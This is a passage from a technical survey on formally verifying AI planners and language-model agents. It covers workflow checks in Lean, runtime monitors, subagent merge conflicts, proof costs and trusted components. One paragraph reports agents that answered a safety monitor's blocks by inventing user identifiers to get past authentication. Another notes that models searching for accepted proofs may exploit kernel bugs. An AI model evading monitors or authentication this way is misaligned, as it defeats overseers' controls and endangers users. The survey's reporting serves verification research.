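Proofs cannot guarantee that the model will propose a good next step, because nobody has an exact definition of one. A checker can only test each proposal as it arrives. Proofs also cannot establish what tools actually do. A payment service, for example, might take the money and then lose its connection, leaving the agent unable to tell whether it has paid. A proof covers this case only if the formal description of the service includes it.

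This division can work well in agents that write proofs. *ShannonProver* (2026) describes a system in which language models choose the steps of cryptographic proofs and the proof assistant EasyCrypt accepts or rejects each one. At the end, EasyCrypt rechecks the whole file from scratch. An error by a model or the orchestrator can waste time, but it can't get an invalid proof accepted. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) describes a system in which an ordinary program does the scheduling by selecting every goal whose dependencies are ready, and only Lean can accept a proof.

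*Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) describes a third system, which uses an agent as its orchestrator. The developers found that agents occasionally broke the intended workflow out of confusion, so they wrote scripts that run before or after a tool call and can block it. The kernel of the Rocq proof assistant rechecks every accepted proof.

All three systems benefit from tasks with an exact definition of success. "Fix this bug" and "find a suitable hotel" have no such definition, so no kernel can check whether an agent has succeeded at them.

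### Lean4Agent's three layers

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies Lean to agents that follow a workflow written in advance. A workflow lists the steps and their order, including branches and loops. For each step, it gives an instruction in ordinary language and the variables that the step reads and writes. A Lean library, FormalAgentLib, checks workflows in three layers.

The first layer checks the workflow's structure, for example that any variable a step reads is either an input or the output of an earlier step. In one faulty workflow, four searches ran in parallel and a later step was supposed to merge their results. Variables from parallel branches stay private unless another step collects them. The workflow lacked that step, so the merging step had nothing to read.

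The second layer checks the meaning of the steps. Each step has a precondition and a postcondition, like an action in PDDL. In one example, a step searches a research paper and returns "snippets", each with a text and a source. The next step requires a summary and "passages", each with a quotation and a page number, so its precondition fails even though each instruction looks reasonable by itself. This layer also tracks what information each step receives. Some steps receive the conversation so far, while others start without it and can't verify an earlier fix unless their input describes it.

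Because the workflow has not run yet, Wang and colleagues assume that the language model can achieve a step's postcondition whenever that step's precondition holds. Under this assumption, which they call LLMExec, a workflow passes if each step's precondition follows from the inputs and the postconditions of earlier steps.

The third layer tests the assumption on recorded runs by checking whether each step's postcondition held. Lean evaluates the conditions that have exact definitions. Python programs check facts outside Lean, such as whether a web address works. A language model judges the rest, such as whether there is enough evidence that a fix is comprehensive. Wang and colleagues counted 1,460 conditions across twelve workflows. Of these, 1,302 were suitable for Lean or a Python program, and 158 needed the language model.

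### What Lean establishes about a workflow

The conditions can be very weak. In one run, an agent had to fix a bug in Django, a framework for building websites. The step that verifies the fix had five postconditions. Four were labels for the second layer, and the check of the run skips them. The fifth required only that the evidence of verification be non-empty text. Lean confirmed that it was, although two tests were still failing. For this step, passing the second layer had meant only that the workflow required some text at the right point.

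The example Wang and colleagues print also cannot represent a step that makes an earlier fact false. Its trace adds each step's postconditions to a list of known facts and never removes any. If a later clean-up step undid the fix, the list would still include the evidence that the fix existed.

A language model wrote the conditions from the workflow's instructions. The researchers checked all 1,460 conditions by hand and found 36 errors, nearly all of them conditions that were too permissive. Correcting the errors did not change whether any workflow passed.

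Most of the theorems in the printed example state that a checking function returns "true" for one workflow, and their proofs use *native_decide*, which bypasses the kernel and which LeanPlan forbids. An ordinary program could check a single workflow just as well. A proof assistant would add more if it were used to prove the checking function correct for every workflow.

LLMExec has a more serious problem. The library includes it as an axiom that, for any step and any state satisfying the step's precondition, there is a state satisfying its postcondition. This covers even steps whose postconditions are impossible, so the axiom implies a contradiction, from which Lean can prove anything. The axiom also doesn't mention the language model's output, so it guarantees only that a suitable state exists, not that the model will produce it.

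The printed workflow checks do not need the axiom, so the contradiction does not invalidate them, but it would undermine any later theorem that relies on the axiom. A safer version would assume that, for the steps of one particular workflow, the state the model actually produces satisfies the postcondition.

### Do workflows that pass the checks perform better?

Wang and colleagues had the language model Claude Opus 4.6 write candidate workflows for two tasks. For each task, they randomly chose three workflows that passed the second layer and three that failed it, and ran them with five other language models. The table gives the average share of problems solved.

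| Benchmark | Passing workflows | Failing workflows | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 58.3% | 43.5% | 14.8 points |
| 100 questions from ELAIP-Bench (understanding AI papers) | 36.6% | 27.5% | 9.1 points |

With only three workflows in each group, one outlier could shift these averages noticeably. The checks also include design advice, such as a rule for multiple-choice questions that earlier verdicts must not influence later ones. Of 40 workflows for ELAIP-Bench, 21 failed, but only 8 still failed without the rules that apply to a workflow as a whole. Part of the difference between the groups' averages therefore shows that these rules are good advice, which is useful but provides little evidence about formal proof.

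Repairing a failing workflow gives better evidence because everything else stays the same. In one bug-fixing workflow, every step started without access to the conversation. Giving the steps that access raised the share of problems solved from 52% to 62% for GPT-5.2 and from 48% to 60% for GLM-5. Repairing one workflow for ELAIP-Bench raised GLM-5's score from 22% to 43%.

On the programming task, having GPT-5.5 read and score the workflows was a poor substitute for the checks. It gave the three passing workflows scores of 2, 0 and 8, and the three failing ones 4, 5 and 8. Its scores agreed better with the checks on ELAIP-Bench.

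A second system, LeanEvolve, revises a workflow after a failed run and tries the same problem again. It raised the share of the programming problems solved by an average of 7.5 percentage points. But the revisions could use the results of the benchmark's own tests, and there was no comparison with rerunning the old workflow, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the formal checks. On 20 ELAIP-Bench questions that had gone wrong at first, revisions guided by the third layer led to a correct answer in 22% of cases, against 15% for revisions by a language model alone, a difference of between one and two questions.

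### Checking agents before, during and after a run

Lean4Agent belongs to a growing field. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for language-model agents, and distinguishes them partly by when the check takes place.

| Time of the check | Example | Reported result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| before the run | AgentProof, which analyses workflow graphs | 27% of 18 workflows had structural defects | needs a fixed workflow |
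| during the run | Agent-C, which prevents forbidden sequences of tool calls | GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7% to 100% | covers only the stated rules |
| after a plan or run | a language model that criticises plans | up to 90% of errors found | gives no guarantee |

Most deployed agents decide on their steps as they go, so they have no fixed workflow to analyse in advance. Runtime checks can handle such agents, but can only examine actions the model has already proposed. VeriGuard combines the two approaches by proving a policy correct beforehand and using it to filter the agent's actions during the run.

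An agent can still fail its task when a monitor blocks its unsafe actions. In a study of customer-service tasks with two openly available models, a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one approach, agents tried others, such as inventing user identifiers to get past authentication. A monitor only rejects actions, whereas a planner that is complete for its domain would find a permitted way to finish the task if one existed.

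Another option is for the language model to translate the user's request into PDDL and leave the planning to a verified planner, but the translation is then the weak point. In their review, Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which GPT-4o wrote syntactically valid PDDL problems in 96.1% of cases but semantically correct ones in only 24.8%. The best model trained for the task reached 34.2%. Where the PDDL was valid but semantically wrong, a verified planner would have returned a correct plan for the wrong problem. Models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, may well do better. The reviewers give this result their lowest rating for certainty, as they do seven of the nine main claims they assess.

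### Two subagents in one repository

The argument for applying planner proofs to agents is that these proofs make conditions explicit, which matters because subagents often share files, data and accounts. Suppose a shop's software has a function that returns an order's total in euros. An orchestrator asks one subagent to make the function return cents, and another to add an invoice page. Both start from the same copy of the repository, so the second subagent sees that the function returns euros and writes the page accordingly. Each patch passes its own tests. The patches change different files, so the version-control system merges them without reporting a conflict, and the invoice shows an order for 20 euros as 2,000 euros.

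Two true-or-false variables are enough to describe the problem. *Total in euros* starts true and *invoice correct* starts false.

| Action | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| convert | total in euros | total no longer in euros; invoice no longer correct |
| write page for euros | total in euros | invoice correct |
| write page for cents | total not in euros | invoice correct |

The first subagent's plan is "convert", and the second's is "write page for euros". Both orders fail the HOL4 conditions, because running "convert" first makes the page's precondition false, and running it second makes the finished page wrong. Adding goals to the subtasks cannot help, since the page is correct only while *total in euros* stays true, and the conversion is meant to make it false. The second subagent has to start from the repository as the first one leaves it, just as each round of a generalized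 plan starts from the state that earlier rounds produced. It then finds a function that returns cents and writes the page for cents.

A bug like the one in the 2015 quotient planner, which came from actions that did nothing, can also arise here, because shell commands that do nothing are common. Suppose an orchestrator tries out a recipe on one module: delete the results file if it exists, run the tests and add the outcome to the file. The file doesn't exist yet, so the deletion does nothing and the recipe works. The orchestrator then gives the recipe to two subagents, each working on a different module. The second subagent deletes the first one's results. The HOL4 repair would have dropped the deletion from each copy of the recipe and kept both results.

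Conflicts between coding agents are common. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) reports on a replay of the merges of 747 pairs of concurrent patches. Textual conflicts occurred in 19.8% of pairs from the same agent and 41.7% of pairs from different agents. Version control detects these conflicts, so they are more a nuisance than a hidden danger.

The euro and cent conflict is semantic, meaning that the texts merge but the behaviour is wrong. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) presents a benchmark that uses hidden tests to find such faults after a clean merge. It is hard to judge how often semantic conflicts occur. The system in *CodeCRDT* (2025) merges all edits automatically, and its developers inspected 60 of 600 runs for semantic conflicts. They report rates of 5–10% overall, 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones, which are inconsistent.

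### Agents without a list of preconditions

The main objection is that an orchestrator rarely has a table of actions like the one above. A large repository contains thousands of functions, and nobody has listed what each piece of code assumes about the others. The theorem about joining plans does not cover conflicts over variables missing from the description. A language model could write the missing preconditions, but the results for PDDL give little reason to rely on its output without further checks.

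Some protection is possible without such a list. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) studies agents that share data. Each operation reads data, spends seconds or minutes generating a response, and then writes the result. The data can change between the read and the write. In one constructed example, an agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June, the user changes the date to 21 June while the agent is drafting its request, and the agent books the old date. Khan also reproduced a real fault in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, in which one write silently erased another.

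Khan used Verus, a verifier for programs in the language Rust, to prove that two methods prevent agents from acting on outdated data. One locks the data while the agent works. The other checks the data again just before the agent writes, and makes the agent start over if anything it read has changed. In experiments, locking used about 1.6 to 2.3 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes), while the final check added about 8% on one workload. The proofs assume that the same input always produces the same output, but Khan acknowledges that deployed systems don't usually run this way.

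In the shop example, the final check works if the conversion finishes first. The subagent writing the invoice page has read a function that has since changed, so it must start again. If the invoice page finishes first, the check misses the conflict. The subagent doing the conversion read the function and searched for code that uses it, but found none because the invoice page had not yet been added. The function itself has not changed, so the check allows the conversion and the invoice breaks. To prevent this, the system would have to record the search too and repeat it before accepting the patch. Running the tests on the merged code could also reveal the fault, if a test compares the invoice with the correct amount.

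Also, an agent can start again only while the effects of its actions can be undone, as with an unmerged patch but not a sent email.

How much an agent can gain from the planner proofs therefore depends on its tools. If an agent can use only a dozen documented booking operations, developers could write down the preconditions and effects of each one. A verified validator could then check a whole plan before the agent makes the first payment. A coding agent with a command shell can take too many different actions for developers to specify them all. Checking for outdated data and testing the merged code are more realistic for such an agent, and the theorem about joining plans mainly helps developers decide which conflicts to look for.

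## What the proofs cost and what they leave on trust

Researchers usually report the effort behind a machine-checked proof in lines of proof script, and occasionally in months. For planning, the line counts differ by more than a factor of ten.

### Lines and months

The largest development concerns actions that take time. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (Wang and Abdulaziz, 2026) describes a system for confirming that a temporal problem has no plan. In one test domain, someone has to mend fuses in a dark cellar by the light of a match. The task is impossible if there are three fuses that take two time units each, the only match burns for five, and only one hand is free. The system translates the problem into a network of timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. Wang and Abdulaziz proved this translation correct in Isabelle/HOL.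 TChecker, an unverified model checker, then searches the network and outputs a certificate, which a verified checker by Wimmer and von Mutius confirms.

| Development | Lines of proof script |
|---|---|
| validator for classical plans | about 3,000 |
| definitions and validator for actions with durations | about 6,500 |
| HOL4 library on transition systems | about 14,000 |
| SAT-based planner | about 17,500 |
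| solver for factored Markov decision processes, with its theory | about 35,000 |
| checker for temporal unsolvability | about 43,000, of which people wrote 23,000 by hand |

Line counts are a rough measure of effort, since Abdulaziz and Kurz could have shortened their proof by using more of Isabelle's automation but preferred to keep it readable. Their 17,500 lines support about 1,200 lines of generated code, a ratio of roughly fifteen to one. The ratio was higher for the operating-system kernel seL4, for which Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues reported about 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C in *seL4* (2009). The proof took about 20 person-years, 11 of them on work specific to this kernel, while designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years.

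Later proofs in the same area took much less time. Abdulaziz and colleagues needed about six months for the first 10,000 lines of the HOL4 library, which covered the top-down bound on plan length. The snapshot and hybrid algorithms then took about two and a half weeks each. Some of the work had little to do with planning. For example, the researchers had to add redundant conditions to the definition of the hybrid algorithm before HOL4 could determine when it terminates.

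Wang and Abdulaziz think it is most likely infeasible to verify a solver that performs as well as the best unverified ones, because such solvers use so many optimisations. They therefore verified only the steps before and after the search. If TChecker crashes, their system gives no answer rather than a wrong one.

### What verification does to running time

Verified programs are slower than unverified ones because their developers leave out optimisations that they would have to prove correct. The proofs themselves add no running time, since the compiled program never executes them. Abdulaziz and Kurz found their encoder an order of magnitude slower than Madagascar's. They did verify some improvements. Their first routine for checking a solver's assignment took time quadratic in the number of variables, and ran for minutes on fairly small problems. They replaced it with one based on search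 trees, proved the two equivalent and made the check about ten times faster.

A constant slowdown may hardly affect how many problems a planner solves. Pereira and colleagues compared LeanPlan with the faster Scorpion without useful heuristics. Within one second, LeanPlan solved 106 competition problems and Scorpion solved 116, but within ten seconds LeanPlan solved 138 and Scorpion 139.

Certificates require more time and storage. On one fuse problem, TChecker needed 140 seconds, but the whole process took 427 because the system also had to read and check an 835-megabyte certificate. TChecker has a better method that searches the same problem in 14 seconds, but the verified checker cannot yet handle the certificates that method produces. Wang and Abdulaziz proved 75 of 397 problems unsolvable, while the unverified model checker nuXmv managed 146 and UPPAAL 66. The verified translation used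 negligible time and memory, so the gap with nuXmv comes from the search method and the certificates.

### When a language model writes the proof

The temporal development also shows proof writing shifting from people to AI. The original part handles true-or-false variables and has 27,400 lines, 83% of which people wrote without AI. A newer part adds numeric variables, such as a robot's battery level. It has 15,800 lines, nearly as many as the entire SAT-based planner, and Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 99% of them.

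The original proof that every plan has a matching run of the automata takes 4,600 lines, and extending it to numbers took another 5,800. A longer proof does not necessarily contain more mathematics, and once a model writes the proof, its length is no longer a good guide to the human effort.

The financial cost can be small. LeanPlan cost about US$17 per domain, excluding the shared library on grounding and search. Most of the saving is in proofs rather than definitions. About 800 of the lines Claude wrote belong to the component that defines numeric temporal problems and their plans. Isabelle's kernel cannot check whether these definitions match PDDL, so a person still has to read them.

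### Is the theorem about the program that runs?

A proof about an algorithm does not rule out mistakes in the program that implements it. For example, the HOL4 definition of the hybrid algorithm for plan length takes two other routines as inputs, picks an arbitrary element from a set, and uses the exact sublist diameter for the smallest parts. A program needs a specific rule for picking the element, and the researchers' program used state counts instead of the exact diameter. The theorem is still valuable because it covers every program that follows the definition, but someone has to check that a given program does.

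Of the faults described in earlier sections, some were in the theory and some in the code. The quotient planner's theory was wrong, yet its program returned correct plans in the experiments. Helve, the checker for unsolvability certificates, had sound rules, but a wrong variable name in its code broke the check.

Isabelle developers usually turn a definition into executable code by stepwise refinement. Abdulaziz and Lammich, for example, replaced the sets in their validator's definition with search trees. Developers prove that each replacement preserves the result, and Isabelle generates code from the last version. In Lean, the program and the theorem can use the same definition from the start.

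| System | What the theorem describes | Unproved steps around it |
|---|---|---|
| quotient planner and plan-length bounds in HOL4 | an algorithm in logic, with some steps left open | the whole program |
| Oates's translation of method preconditions | a mathematical construction | any program that performs it |
| verified plan validators | functions that Isabelle exports as code | parser |
| SAT-based planner | functions that Isabelle exports as code | parser, Fast Downward's translator |
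| temporal unsolvability checker | functions that Isabelle exports as code | parser, grounder |
| generalized plans in Lean | the program that runs | Python conversion between PDDL and Lean |
| LeanPlan | the program that runs | parser |

Lean4Agent does not fit on this scale, since its theorems concern the description of a workflow and not the agent that carries it out.

### From the problem file to the answer

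Even a proof about the running program requires trusting several things. For example, Wang and Abdulaziz list what their temporal checker relies on: the parser, the grounder, Isabelle's kernel and code generator, the compiler, the hardware, and the runtime system. Users must also trust the formal definitions.

The parser reads the PDDL file, and the grounder fills in the objects, turning "load any parcel" into "load parcel 7". If either of them loses the drive out action from the delivery problem, the remaining three actions cannot deliver the parcel. The checker then correctly certifies that the altered problem is unsolvable, but the user posed a different problem. An extra action would not make the certificate wrong for the original problem, because if no plan exists with more actions, none exists with fewer. In a plan validator, however, an extra action could make an invalid plan acceptable,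 while a missing one can only cause a valid plan to be rejected.

Wang and Abdulaziz use this asymmetry in the translation. They test numeric conditions only at the start and end of an action, even when PDDL requires them to hold throughout. The automata can therefore simulate some invalid plans, so the system may fail to recognise an unsolvable problem. However, an "unsolvable" verdict is still sound because the automata can simulate every valid plan.

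Pereira and colleagues verified LeanPlan's grounding, so only its parser must be trusted at this stage. LeanPlan also checks before each search that the actions in the user's file are exactly those the proof is about. Stein and colleagues convert each problem with a Python program and argue on paper that the program is correct.

The definitions can be wrong in details as small as division. PDDL uses real numbers, while division in the formal model of timed automata rounds down to a whole number. If an action requires half the fuel to be more than zero and the van has one unit, the action is possible in PDDL. In the formal model, half of one is zero, so the action is blocked and a solvable problem may appear unsolvable. The temporal checker rejects all problems that involve division.

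Code generation can introduce the same kind of mismatch. Integers in Isabelle have no upper limit, but a developer can tell the code generator to replace them with a number type from the target language, and Isabelle does not verify that choice. With 64-bit integers, a large enough sum would crash the program or give a wrong number, even though the theorem about unlimited integers is true. Wang and Abdulaziz chose arbitrary-precision integers.

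The generated code then goes through a compiler. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested C compilers on randomly generated programs and found that every one sometimes produced wrong code without warning. The temporal checker uses MLton, a Standard ML compiler. CakeML, a language closely related to Standard ML, has had a verified compiler since 2014, and using it could remove much of this risk.

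Kernels have had faults as well. Kunčar and Popescu (2015), in *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL*, showed that Isabelle accepted a circular definition. The example declares a truth value *c*, defines a type *T* whose elements are "true" and *c*, and then defines *c* to mean that *T* has two different elements. If *c* is true, *T* has only one element, so *c* is false. If *c* is false, *T* has two, so *c* is true. A user could prove anything from this contradiction. Isabelle's developers have since fixed the problem. *Coq Coq Correct!* (Sozeau, Boulier and colleagues, 2020) reports about one critical bug a year in Coq, the proof assistant now called Rocq.

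Someone trying to prove a true theorem is unlikely to hit such a fault by accident. A language model that tries many ways to get a proof accepted is more likely to hit one, which is one reason Stein and colleagues recheck the finished file with a separate checker. Unsound axioms can make false statements provable even when the kernel has no fault, as Lean4Agent's contradictory assumption about language models showed.

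### Where verified software has failed

Researchers outside planning have measured which of these parts fail in practice. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested three distributed systems, each with a machine-checked proof, and found 16 bugs.

| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and disk | 11 |
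| specification | 3 |
| verification tools | 2 |

None of the bugs found were in the proved protocols. One bug let a client inject extra commands because the connecting code encoded requests incorrectly. VAL's confusion of object names is a similar fault, and a parser in front of a verified planner could easily contain another.

The compiler study had similar results. One of the compilers tested, CompCert, has a machine-checked proof for most of its stages. Yang and colleagues found wrong-code bugs in its unverified front end. They also found that its formal model of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of certain numbers, so CompCert could emit instructions the processor cannot represent. About six CPU-years of testing found no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's optimising stages, where all the other compilers had bugs.

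Both studies had few verified systems to examine, and testing can't show that the proved parts are free of bugs. But the bugs they found were consistently in places the proofs did not cover, and the verified planners have the same weak points.

### Would testing be a better use of the time?

The case for testing is strong. Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs in three years by generating programs and comparing the compilers' results. The same kind of comparison revealed plans that Madagascar had missed. Fonseca and colleagues' tool for testing the boundary between verified and unverified code could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs they found. The seL4 proof took five times as much work as the kernel, not counting the general-purpose tools and libraries. A planning team with one month would almost certainly find more bugs by testing on randomly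 generated problems than by starting a proof.

seL4 also provides the best-known count on the other side. Testing and early use, including student projects, had revealed 16 defects in the C code when the main proof effort began. The proof revealed another 144. Klein and colleagues describe most of these as simple slips, such as typing errors and misreadings of the specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. The comparison favours proof somewhat, because nobody had tested the kernel as intensively as Yang and colleagues tested compilers. A longer campaign would have found some of the 144 more cheaply.

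Testing helps least when a planner wrongly reports that no plan exists. A tester will notice the error only if another program finds a plan, and for large problems perhaps no program can. The false formula for plan length could have caused this failure. Abdulaziz and colleagues give the example of a spacecraft that relies on such a bound and gives up on a task it could have done.

Proofs and tests can therefore cover different parts of the system. A proof is most worthwhile for a small component that many users share, such as a validator or a certificate checker, and for any claim that no plan exists. Tests are the obvious choice for the parser and the translator. A tester could, for example, write each parsed problem back out as PDDL and compare it with the original file, which would expose a lost action before the problem reaches the verified part.
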